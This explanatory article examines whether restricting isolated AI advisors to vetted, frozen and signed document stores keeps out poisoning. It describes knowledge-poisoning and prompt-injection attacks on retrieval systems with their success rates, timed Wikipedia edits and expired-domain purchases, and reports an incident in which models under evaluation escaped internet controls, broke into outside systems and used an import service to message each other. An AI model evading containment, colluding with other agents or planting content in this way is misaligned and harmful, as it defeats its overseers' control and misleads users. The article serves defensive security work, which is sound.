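# Restricting isolated AI advisors to vetted, frozen and signed documents

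## An AI advisor that answers from a read-only library

An isolated advisor is an AI system that only answers users' questions in text. It has no live connection to outside networks, and it does not send messages or run other machines. Many such advisors also search a document store, a collection of texts loaded by their operators, for material to use in their answers. Some operators restrict this store by admitting only documents that a reviewer has approved, fixing the whole collection at one date, or accepting only files with a valid digital signature. The signature is a code that shows who approved a file and that it has not changed since. These restrictions are meant to keep false claims and hidden commands out of what the system reads.

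Two lines of research are relevant to whether this works. AI safety theorists wrote about question-answering machines long before useful ones existed, mostly because they feared what a very capable machine might do to the people consulting it. In the 2020s, security researchers began planting false texts in searchable collections and counting how often a language model repeated them.

### The oracle and its module

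The theoretical literature calls an isolated advisor an oracle. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle. They assumed that its background information sits in a separate read-only module, which the operators can connect and disconnect.

Under that assumption, the operators can reset the oracle after an answer without having to teach it everything again, because its knowledge is stored separately from the system that reasons. They can withhold a subject by disconnecting the material that covers it, or ask the same question twice with different material connected and compare the answers. Since the oracle cannot write to the module, it cannot leave notes there for a later run of itself.

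Read-only access prevents the oracle from changing the library, but it doesn't restrict people. Whoever maintains the library can still load a forged document, and the oracle will read it along with the rest. The one-way arrangement is enough if the concern is the oracle itself, but guarding against forgers requires controlling what gets loaded.

The philosopher David Chalmers also wanted to restrict input, for a different reason. A blog report of one of his talks, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists "no external input" among his conditions for developing a powerful AI inside a simulated world. He wanted to keep the AI ignorant of the outside world because an AI that could observe its keepers' reactions might learn to manipulate them into letting it out. An advisor must know about the real world to be useful, so for an advisor the condition has to be weakened to requiring that somebody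 choose what it learns.

Later work on oracles focuses more on output. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box is perfect and points out that the oracle still affects the world through its answers. It proposes two designs. In the first, the oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system scores it instead. In the second, the oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. The first design still depends on trusted input, because the scoring system has to learn the true outcome from a source fixed in advance. Its safety argument also holds only if the scoring system resists manipulation.

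### How a question finds its passages

Today's nearest equivalent of the read-only module is a document store with retrieval, where a system finds the passages that best match a question and places them in the model's input. Lewis and Perez (2020) gave the method its usual name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model, which already stores facts from training in its weights, to a searchable index of Wikipedia.

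*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Before anyone asks it, software splits every document in the store into passages, so a long article about OpenAI becomes a sequence of short texts. *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) defines a document as such a sequence. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Operators can encode the whole store once, as *RocketQA* (2020) explains, because the encoding of a passage does not depend on the question.

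When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too. The software then gives every passage a score, commonly the dot product of the two vectors:

score(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here q is the question, p is the passage, and E_Q and E_P are the two encoders. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the question becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a passage naming Sam Altman as chief executive becomes (0.9, 0.5). The score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02. A passage about the company's offices, at (0.2, 0.7), scores 0.58 and ranks lower. Older search tools depended on shared words, but vector comparison can match a question about a "CEO" to a passage about a "chief executive". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) showed that vector comparison can do better than those older tools.

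The software keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often five. Many production systems then add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*). Finally, the software pastes the remaining passages into the prompt beside the question, and the language model reads both to write its answer.

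Suppose someone now adds a passage to the store stating that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. Because it concerns the same company and office, its vector might be (0.88, 0.52), and its score, to two decimals, is also 1.02. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, and no step before the model reads the passages checks whether they are true. The model then has only the passages and its own training to work from.

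### Inward contamination

Inward contamination is the entry of false claims or hidden instructions into an advisor through the texts it reads. It is the reverse of a leak. A closely related term is knowledge poisoning, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines as inserting malicious content before retrieval, so that the content can persist across queries. This persistence makes a document store worth attacking, because someone who plants a document in it once can affect every later user whose question retrieves that document, without needing further access to the system.

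The sentence about Tim Cook is a false claim. *RAGuard* (2026) calls this kind of attack factual poisoning, in which an adversary adds fabricated facts to change the system's answers. A document can also contain a hidden instruction to the model, for example to name Tim Cook whenever somebody asks who runs OpenAI. Security researchers call that prompt injection. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, saying that its planted texts "encode a false fact, not an instruction".

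Someone checking documents can spot a command to a language model more easily than a false claim. A command doesn't belong in a maintenance manual or a legal digest, and even a reader who knows nothing about the subject can see that it is out of place. A false claim has the same form as a true one, so the reader has to know the right answer or look it up to catch the error.

Some experimental evidence points the same way. Yang and colleagues ran several older attacks with and without a reranker that was not built for security and that they had trained only on ordinary, harmless documents. The reranker reduced the success rate of texts carrying instructions from 67.2% of questions to 2.4%, but reduced that of PoisonedRAG's false claims from 72.6% only to 34.8%. The comparison covers one question set and one small language model, and a reranker scores texts for relevance, not honesty.

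Honest errors are different from planted ones, although the user may see the same wrong answer. A stale document is genuine and was once correct but no longer applies. For example, a news story from 18 November 2023 that names Mira Murati as OpenAI's interim chief executive was correct that day and out of date within the week. Other documents contain mistakes. Retrieval does not distinguish between them, and a signature on any of them would be valid. The model can also give wrong answers from good documents. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, before anyone had planted any documents, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly, depending on the question set.

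An attacker writes a poisoned document for a chosen question and tries to make sure that it ranks high and the model believes it. A stale news story, by contrast, is in the store by accident and competes with better stories on the same subject. Success rates from poisoning experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often honest errors mislead an advisor. The remedies for the two problems can also conflict, since freezing a store keeps out later forgeries but lets its documents go stale.

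### How often planted texts succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which a poisoned document produces the answer the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues set the benchmark in 2024. They used three public question sets, each with its own store of texts. Natural Questions and HotpotQA use Wikipedia passages, about 2.7 million and 5.2 million of them, and MS-MARCO uses about 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each of 100 questions per set, the researchers picked a wrong answer and added five texts to the store to promote it. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not read the store, query the language model or inspect the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system still gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO.

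Those figures are partly due to the set-up. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the planted texts could fill every place. They filled nearly all of them on HotpotQA and 96% on Natural Questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the general objection that the method works only when poisoned texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved passages.

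The objection is fair, but retrieving more passages gives only limited protection. When Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 passages retrieved and still only five planted, it succeeded on 67%, 87% and 64% of questions. Most of the other 45 passages presumably did not contain the right answer either, so five that agreed on a wrong one could still determine the response. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) returned to the full HotpotQA store with three newer open models and did not count an attack as successful if the answer also mentioned the correct name. The success rate was still 89% to 91%, though filters that look for clusters of similar passages cut it to 2% or 3%.

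More recent attacks need fewer texts. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to one document per question, which is closer to the case of someone who gets a single file past a gatekeeper. It also tests the older PoisonedRAG method under the same limit for comparison.

| Test by | Planted texts | Per question | Texts in the store | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
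| Zou and colleagues | False claims (PoisonedRAG) | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Zou and colleagues | Instructions | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| Lu and colleagues | False claims (PoisonedRAG) | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| Lu and colleagues | False claims (ToxicRAG) | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The results in the last two rows should be read with caution because of the store sizes. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed fewer than 130 genuine passages, so a planted text had little competition. Their lowest success rates come from MS-MARCO, where the store was largest. Planted texts there reached the top five for 66% of questions and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%, so the attack mostly failed when the text wasn't retrieved and rarely when it was. Evidence from a different one-document attack suggests that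 small stores do not fully explain the high success rates. Yang and colleagues tried two variants of the method from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* on Natural Questions, and these succeeded about 85% of the time without a reranker, and 3% and 27% of the time with one.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Lu and colleagues used models with four to eight billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues left out closed commercial models. In the 2024 tests, greater capability gave little protection. GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer on 97%, 93% and 92% of questions, compared with 97%, 98% and 96% for the smallest version of LLaMA-2. A current model may well reject the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, but it can reject false claims only where training has already taught it the answer. Operators often build a document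 store precisely for questions that training doesn't cover, such as those about an organisation's own procedures.

### The case for a restricted store

All of these experiments start with the attacker's text already in the store. Lu and colleagues say their evaluation does not cover whether a real deployment would allow this. The chance that an attacker changes an answer is the chance of getting a text into the store, multiplied by the chance that the text works once it is there. The success rates above estimate the second chance, which is high. A restricted store is meant to make the first chance small, and the argument for it needs six premises.

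1. Isolation means that only chosen documents enter. An advisor without a live connection cannot fetch a web page in the middle of an answer, so every text in its store is there because some person or process put it there. The choice may still have been careless. An operator who copies a million web pages onto an isolated machine has chosen them only in a thin sense.

2. Freezing stops later tampering. Once the operators have made a snapshot, a copy fixed at one date, an attacker who edits the original page changes nothing that the advisor reads. A text that somebody planted before that date stays in the copy for as long as the operators use it.

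3. Provenance checks keep outsiders' documents out. A provenance record shows where a document came from, who signed it and what has happened to it since, and the retrieval software can refuse anything without an acceptable record. This works against strangers. Zou and colleagues also name the insider as a possible attacker on a company's private store, and an insider's document would arrive with its papers in order.

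4. Vetting catches the rest. Vetting is a review of content, by people or software, before a document enters the store. It has to deal with whatever gets past the checks on origin, including false claims in documents from respectable sources. It also depends on freezing, because a reviewer's approval is worth little if the text can change afterwards.

5. The store is the only way in. If false claims or instructions can reach the advisor by another route, the first four premises may all be true and the advisor may still give the attacker's answer. The model's weights are one obvious candidate, since they hold what the model learned from texts that the store's reviewers never saw.

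6. The loss of freshness and coverage is bearable. Coverage is the share of the questions put to the advisor that the store contains enough to answer. Almost everything an operator does to strengthen the other premises makes this one harder to satisfy. A shorter list of trusted sources leaves more questions without an answer, and a slower review means that documents are older on the day they go in.

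## Network isolation and document integrity in classified and enterprise systems

The first premise, that only chosen documents enter, is close to true by definition, because a person or a scheduled transfer has to bring each one in. But people on disconnected networks still import the news, maps, software updates and reports from other organisations that they need. Isolation limits where documents can enter, but doesn't determine which ones do or how closely anybody looks at them first.

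Governments isolate networks mainly to keep secrets from getting out, a goal known in computer security as confidentiality. Integrity is the separate goal of protecting data from improper changes and keeping bad data out. An isolated network can keep secrets very well with almost no integrity protection in place.

### Why secrecy rules don't keep out false documents

Military computer security had so far dealt with who may see classified information. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed rules for who may change information. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Everyone should be able to read it because many unimportant programs use it, but logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, when a malicious change could do serious harm. A single security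 level cannot express that everyone may read a file and no one may change it, so Biba gave each file a second level, based on the damage that sabotaging it could cause.

Much of an advisor's document store resembles that database. A maintenance manual for a common truck isn't secret, but a wrong brake setting in it could kill someone.

The two goals also differ in what an attacker needs. Nobody can leak a secret without reading it first, as Purdue University's *Access Control* lecture notes point out, but a person can introduce bad data without reading anything. Keeping outsiders off a network therefore protects its secrets fairly directly. It protects much less against an outsider who publishes a false web page and waits for someone inside to import it. Lampson's well-known confinement problem of 1973 also concerns outward leaks. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de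 Witt, 2026) describes it as the problem of how to prevent a program that processes confidential information from passing it to a third party.

Integrity in Biba's sense also does not guarantee that a document is true. He counts a system as having integrity if it keeps to a defined code of behaviour, without assuming that the code is good. Similarly, a high integrity level on a document means that trusted people or programs handled it, but the document may have been wrong from the start.

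### Bell-LaPadula, Biba and Clark-Wilson

The standard rules for confidentiality take their name from Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, the first report on their model. Each user or program, called a subject, has a security level, and so does each file, called an object. The levels might be Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. With sl for the security level, s for a subject and o for an object, the rules are:

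s may read o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s)

s may write to o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o)

The first rule forbids reading up, so a program at the Secret level cannot open a Top Secret file. The second forbids writing down, so that program cannot copy what it has read to an unclassified file. Together, the rules allow information to move only to the same level or a higher one, even if a program misbehaves.

Biba's strict integrity policy reverses both rules. With il for the integrity level:

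s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)

s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

The writing rule stops a less trusted program from altering more trusted data, an act Biba calls a direct threat. The reading rule deals with indirect threats, where an attacker supplies bad data that the victim then uses. Biba compares direct threats to a knife attack and indirect threats to poisoned food. Inward contamination is an indirect threat because the attacker never needs to touch the advisor.

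A total ban on reading less trusted data is severe, and Biba also describes a milder policy, the low-water mark. A subject may read anything, but its integrity level falls to that of the worst thing it has read:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

Suppose the levels run from 1 to 3 and an advisor starts at 3. It reads a checked manual at level 3 and stays at 3. It then reads an imported blog post at level 1 and drops to min(3, 1) = 1. Reading the manual again leaves it at min(1, 3) = 1. From then on, the advisor cannot write to any file above level 1.

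Biba proved that this policy prevents bad data from reaching more trusted files. After a program reads a file, the program's integrity level is no higher than the file's, and it can write only to files at or below its own level. Each copy is therefore at the same level as its source or lower, so a chain of copies of any length can't raise the data's level.

He still called the way the policy would work in practice "rather disagreeable". A program that reads something with a lower level can lose the ability to write to files it needs to change, and only restarting the program restores its level. He also considered letting the levels of files fall, but careless programs could then eventually reduce every program and file to the lowest level. Improper changes would still happen, although people could see that they had.

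None of these policies gives a low-trust document a way to become a trusted one. David Clark and David Wilson supplied one in 1987, in a model based on commercial bookkeeping. In their model, only certified procedures can change trusted data. For example, a clerk updates the ledger by running a certified posting program, which records what it did, instead of editing the ledger directly. Data from outside must go through a procedure that either turns them into trusted data or rejects them. The people who certify a procedure may not run it.

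An import desk for a document store fits this model well. Documents arrive untrusted, a certified procedure accepts or refuses them, and a log records who ran it. The protection depends on what the procedure checks. If it only scans for known viruses, an accepted document may still be false.

### A news article on a secret network

Suppose an analyst uses an advisor on a Secret-level network. The advisor's store contains manuals and assessments that her agency has checked. A colleague imports a newspaper article reporting that a foreign port has closed. The article is Unclassified, and its integrity level is low because nobody at the agency has checked the story. The analyst asks whether a ship can dock at the port next week, and the advisor retrieves the article.

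| Rules in force | May the advisor read the article? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula | Yes, it is below the advisor's security level | The advisor uses the article, and its answer may not go into an unclassified file |
| Biba, strict | No, it is below the advisor's integrity level | The advisor answers without the article |
| Biba, low-water mark | Yes | The advisor falls to the article's level and cannot write to trusted files |
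| Clark-Wilson | Only after a certified procedure accepts it | The advisor treats the article as trusted |

In the first row, if the port is open and the story was planted, the attack succeeds without anyone breaking a secrecy rule. In the second row, if the story is true, the advisor may send a ship to a closed port. The strict policy excludes the article whether or not it is true.

Each document needs two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. Ray (2018) shows why a single label cannot serve both purposes. The advisor could read the article only if the article's level were no higher and no lower than its own, so no information could flow between levels. With two labels, the article would be "Unclassified, low integrity" and a checked assessment would be "Secret, high integrity".

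Retrieval makes the low-water mark fall quickly, because an advisor reads several passages for each answer and the lowest-integrity one sets the level. Suppose a tenth of the passages in a store have low integrity and retrieval picks five regardless of level. If the picks are independent, the chance that at least one has low integrity is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 50 passages it is over 99%. Real retrieval doesn't pick at random, and low-integrity passages may cluster in a few subjects, but a mixed store could easily produce so many low-trust answers that analysts start to ignore the label.

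The restart that Biba thought inconvenient is easier for an advisor. If the operators clear the model's input after each session and the model has saved nothing, the next session can start at the highest level. But the article is still in the store, and the next question about the port may retrieve it.

### How documents reach a disconnected network

Staff can carry files across on a disk, or the operators can install a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, often called a data diode. On a secret network the link normally points inward, so the operators can import files without opening a route for secrets to leave. The Bell-LaPadula model permits this flow from a lower security level to a higher one. The link does not stop false documents, because they travel in the permitted direction.

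Operators can also inspect files as they enter the isolated network. Software can scan a file for malicious code or convert it to a simpler format that removes any active code. This helps against conventional attacks, which rely on the computer executing code. But a poisoned document can do harm through its text alone, which remains even after conversion to plain text because the document would be useless without it. A signature can add evidence of who approved the file, but operators still have to define what approval means in the import procedure.

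To judge the first premise for a particular system, it helps to know what may enter the system, who approves it, how it crosses and how often. Published accounts of classified AI systems partly describe what may enter, but contain very little about approval, transfer method or frequency.

### Published accounts of classified systems

In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had placed a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection, on a network that only the US government could reach. A Microsoft executive called it the first large language model to run fully separated from the internet (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). About 10,000 people could in theory use it, although the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. The model was static, meaning it could read files but did not learn from them.

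Microsoft justified the static design on confidentiality grounds, saying it kept the model "clean" by preventing it from absorbing secret information. The design also has an integrity benefit, since a false file could mislead the model while it was reading but could not alter it permanently. Manson does not report who approved the files, how they reached the network or how often new ones arrived.

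Anthropic's Claude also reached classified networks, through a 2024 deal in which Palantir and Amazon Web Services supplied the secure software and cloud. German (2026) reported in the Fortune article *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that, until early 2026, Claude was one of the few language models the Defense Department had approved for those networks. The Pentagon then barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic, in a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and the case was still in court in April 2026. The Pentagon's own chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and drew more than a million users, but as of April 2026 it handled only unclassified work. German names Ask Sage, Palantir and Scale AI as suppliers whose products can retrieve data from top-secret stores.

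German's account gives the most detail on what such an advisor reads. A commercial model runs on secure servers, and a separate retrieval layer pulls documents from a private library that contains only what the user needs to know. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library on Iraq, perhaps with recent classified reports on naval deployments, and the system finds nothing there if asked about Chinese military technology. Many of these systems erase questions and answers at the end of a session.

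Several companies supply parts of this layer. Unstructured cleans and converts files, including classified formats, so that software can search them. Arize AI tests and monitors retrieval for errors and invented answers. Ask Sage sells the interface where users ask approved models questions, and about 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribe to it.

These measures are all meant to stop the wrong person from learning a secret, but some also limit contamination. A false report in the Iraq library cannot mislead an analyst who has access only to the China library. But a small library may contain few documents that contradict the false one. Monitoring for invented answers also helps little here, because an advisor that faithfully repeats a false report isn't inventing anything. German describes in some detail how files are converted, but not who approves their content, how they cross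 into the secure network or how often the libraries change.

Imported data can have a more lasting influence in a newer system from Palantir. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that the system, introduced in June 2026, runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on disconnected government networks. Agencies can train the models on their own data, keep the resulting weights, and continue refining them with new data and feedback from live operations. An operator using Microsoft's static model could remove a false file's effect on later answers by deleting the file, but deletion may not be enough if an agency has already trained a model on it.

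Palantir says its software includes explicit data authorisation, enforced isolation and full auditability. An audit trail could help investigators trace a bad answer to the file behind it. "Authorisation" could mean that somebody has judged a file reliable, or only that a given user may see it, and Mitchell's report leaves this unclear. It also doesn't specify how or how often data enter the network.

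The US Air Force's plans have a similar emphasis. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) describes the danger that retrieval will give an analyst a document above the analyst's clearance. It summarises a proposal by Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions to keep one searchable index and filter it by each document's attributes, instead of splitting the data into separate collections. As Collins presents it, the proposal covers only classification, but the same filter could also check an integrity label, which would come close to enforcing Biba's reading rule during retrieval.

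These networks may import documents carefully despite the lack of published detail. Agencies have good reasons not to describe their transfer procedures to people who might exploit them, and military networks had rules for moving files long before they had language models. But an outsider cannot check the first premise for any of these systems. The suppliers mostly advertise protection against leaks.

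An assumption in Biba's report may help to explain this. Biba thought it impractical to rate people separately for disclosure and sabotage, since someone trusted not to reveal information is unlikely to alter it maliciously. This seems reasonable for deliberate sabotage by staff, although it offers no protection against trusted staff who do alter information maliciously. It has little bearing on honest mistakes, because an officer with a security clearance has been judged able to keep secrets but may still fail to recognise a planted news story.

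### Assistants that index incoming email

Many office assistants, by contrast, search a company's files, calendars and messages on behalf of an employee, and the index can include email from outside the company. Anyone who knows an employee's address can add a document to the store by emailing them. The sender needs no company account, and nobody has to approve the message before the assistant can retrieve it. Spam filters may stop some hostile messages, but a short, polite email with a false delivery date looks like ordinary business.

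In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an outsider's email to make the assistant reveal company data. In such an attack, the assistant reads a low-integrity message and then acts with the access rights of a trusted employee, a combination that Biba's reading rule forbids.

An isolated advisor is much less vulnerable to that kind of attack. Even if it obeyed a hidden instruction to reveal a secret, it would have no network connection to send the secret to the attacker. The instruction could still make it give its own user a false answer, which requires no outbound connection. If staff export mailboxes to the isolated network every night so that the advisor can search them, outsiders can again add text to the store by emailing staff, with a delay of up to a day.

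### OpenAI's offline training

Isolation has also become more common at AI companies, for a different reason. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It wants to block outward connections so that a model that has not finished its safety training cannot reach and damage computers elsewhere.

The policy followed an incident in July 2026, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through an internal service that OpenAI used to import software packages. Agents that were meant to be separate also wrote files to that service and used it as a message board.

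The incident matters for document stores because an import service is a connection, whatever its purpose. Biba's report requires that every access go through the access-control mechanism and that nobody be able to tamper with it. OpenAI's package service did not meet the first requirement, since it gave the models a route that the other controls didn't cover. A store that updates itself through a similar service might have the same weakness. A physical one-way link, or a disk that staff carry by hand, would make that particular escape much harder.

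In September, an agent working on a search task found another route out, using a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. Any reply from the chatbot would have been text that nobody at OpenAI had chosen, so a gap in outward containment can also let unvetted material in. OpenAI now has its strongest models test the boundary. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings.

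An advisor that only answers questions has far fewer opportunities of this kind than an agent that can run code. The containment also ends when a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff. It can then reach the internet again, along with the company's Slack messages and source code.

Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's models use a stored copy of the web during training instead of the live one. This keeps the models from acting on real websites, which is OpenAI's goal. But unless OpenAI also filtered the pages for accuracy, the models can still read any false claims on the copied pages.

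## What freezing a document store guarantees

The second premise of the case for a restricted store is that freezing it stops later tampering. OpenAI's stored copy of the web, for example, may contain false claims, but nobody can add new ones by editing a live page. The premise holds if the operators freeze everything that affects a search and can check that it has stayed frozen.

### What a snapshot has to include

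A folder of documents that nobody edits can still produce different search results from one month to the next, because the search software can change. A complete snapshot therefore fixes five things:

- the documents, as exact files
- the passages that software cut from them
- the vector for each passage
- the index, a data structure that lets the software find similar vectors quickly
- the encoder that computes the vectors, because it also has to encode every new question

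Changing the encoder can have a large effect on search results. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) searched the same 5,000 documents with three widely used encoders and compared the top 50 results for 100 questions. On average, any two encoders had only 43% to 54% of their results in common. An operator who upgrades the encoder of a frozen store may therefore replace about half of what a search returns.

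Adding documents changed the results less. When the researchers enlarged a collection of about 7,920 documents by a quarter, about a fifth of the earlier top-50 results dropped out, and the rest kept their order. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and took up roughly the same share of the top 50.

The index matters because many indexes are approximate. They save time by skipping most comparisons, and which ones they skip can depend on how the software built the index. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) rebuilt a common type of index from identical vectors and got different results for 3 of 33 queries. Wang and Tallent found that an existing index can return identical results on every run. Operators should copy the finished index instead of rebuilding it, or use exact search if the store is small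 enough.

Recomputing the passages and vectors is also risky, because a change of hardware can alter them. Suzuki built a system that checks public documents on medical devices against regulatory guidance, and moved it to a different type of graphics processor without changing the software. The text that the system read from scanned pages changed in 10 of 43 documents, and every document's vectors changed slightly. The model then received different passages for 126 of 776 assessments. Saving the finished passages and vectors avoids most of these changes, but the software still has to encode each new question, so a full record includes the hardware too.

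### Hashes and hash trees

Operators can check that a snapshot has not changed by computing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. Changing even one letter produces a code that looks unrelated to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same code.

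A hash tree, or Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes of many files into one. Suppose a store holds four documents, D1 to D4. With H for the hash function and + for joining two codes end to end, the software computes:

h1 = H(D1), h2 = H(D2), h3 = H(D3), h4 = H(D4)

h12 = H(h1 + h2), h34 = H(h3 + h4)

root = H(h12 + h34)

D2 is a brake manual, and someone changes "tighten" to "loosen" in one sentence. The table shows the effect with invented four-character codes.

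| Hash | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| h1 (tyre guide) | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| h2 (brake manual) | 9c04 | e71b |
| h3 (fuel guide) | 52d8 | 52d8 |
| h4 (parts list) | b60e | b60e |
| h12 | 17c9 | 8a35 |
| h34 | d4f2 | d4f2 |
| root | 6b80 | 02ee |

The operators can tell whether anything has changed by comparing only the root. If it differs, they look one level down, see that h34 still matches, and follow the other branch to the brake manual. A tree of about a million documents has only 20 levels below the root.

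The tree also lets software check one document without reading the others. The software can compute h2 from the brake manual, h12 from h1 and h2, and the root from h12 and h34, then compare this root with the recorded one. In a store of a million documents, each check needs 20 stored hashes, so an advisor could check every document it retrieves. The operators can add the passages, vectors, index and encoder to the tree as further files, so that the root covers the whole snapshot.

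The recorded root has to be stored somewhere an attacker cannot reach. An insider who edits a document in place may also be able to recompute the tree, and the new tree will be consistent. Only an independent copy of the old root, perhaps on another system or on paper, will reveal the change.

If the root still matches, nothing in the snapshot has changed since the operators recorded it, but the match doesn't show that the content was sound at that time. If the brake manual already wrongly said "loosen" on the day of the freeze, the root will still match with that error in place.

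### Changing links and predictable snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset, and then measured the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could make such changes. The two weaknesses they found in datasets for training models also affect document stores filled from the web.

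The content behind a frozen list of links can still change. Publishers of large image datasets such as LAION-400M distribute web addresses with captions, because sharing the images themselves would raise cost, privacy and copyright problems. Users download the images later, sometimes after years. By then a domain's owner may have let it expire, and anyone can buy it and put new content at the same addresses.

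Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets in 2022 and found that 0.29% to 6.48% of the images in each were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for under $60 a year. The researchers bought some of the domains, logged the requests and returned only an error message. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

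Shares this small can influence training. In a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and caused a model to misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

A document store could be easier to poison this way than an image dataset. An attacker who replaces images cannot change their captions, which are part of the fixed list, but the new owner of a text page can write about any subject. If an operator approves a list of pages in January and downloads them in June, an attacker may need only one lapsed domain to plant a document aimed at a particular question.

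The other weakness affects datasets that do contain copies of the content. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots, and an attacker can insert a false edit just before the copying software reaches an article. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia started its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software went through the articles in order of their ID numbers and took nearly a day, at almost the same pace every time. An attacker could therefore estimate when it would copy a given article:

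predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the software copied an article nine hours into its last run, the attacker should expect it to copy the article about nine hours into this one. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but Carlini and colleagues found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Once the software has copied the false text, a later correction to the live article does not change that snapshot.

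An edit made too early may be reverted before the software copies the article, and an edit made too late misses the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing and one attempt per article could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers worked from Wikipedia's public edit history and made no edits themselves. Their estimates leave out account bans and limits on editing speed, which would stop anyone from vandalising millions of articles. But someone who wants to mislead an advisor on one question needs to poison only one article, and can try again at the next snapshot.

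The researchers proposed a different remedy for each weakness. For lists of links, the publisher can add a SHA-256 hash of each item, and the user's software can discard anything that no longer matches. The check stops the attack completely but also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

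The publisher of a snapshot can copy articles in random order or hold the copy back for review. The average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia was about 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours in random order, a malicious edit made at a random moment would fail to enter the snapshot about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of the time. Holding the copy back works better against an attacker who knows the schedule. Wikipedia could keep each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method helps much with a subtle false claim that the moderators accept as true.

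Carlini and colleagues also suggested public logs of hashes, so that somebody would notice if a publisher gave different users different versions of a dataset.

By the paper's 2024 revision, six of the ten datasets had added hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool had an option to check them. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version had no hashes. Two older datasets had hashes before the study, but nearly all the tools people used to download them ignored the hashes. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers reported no change to its snapshot schedule.

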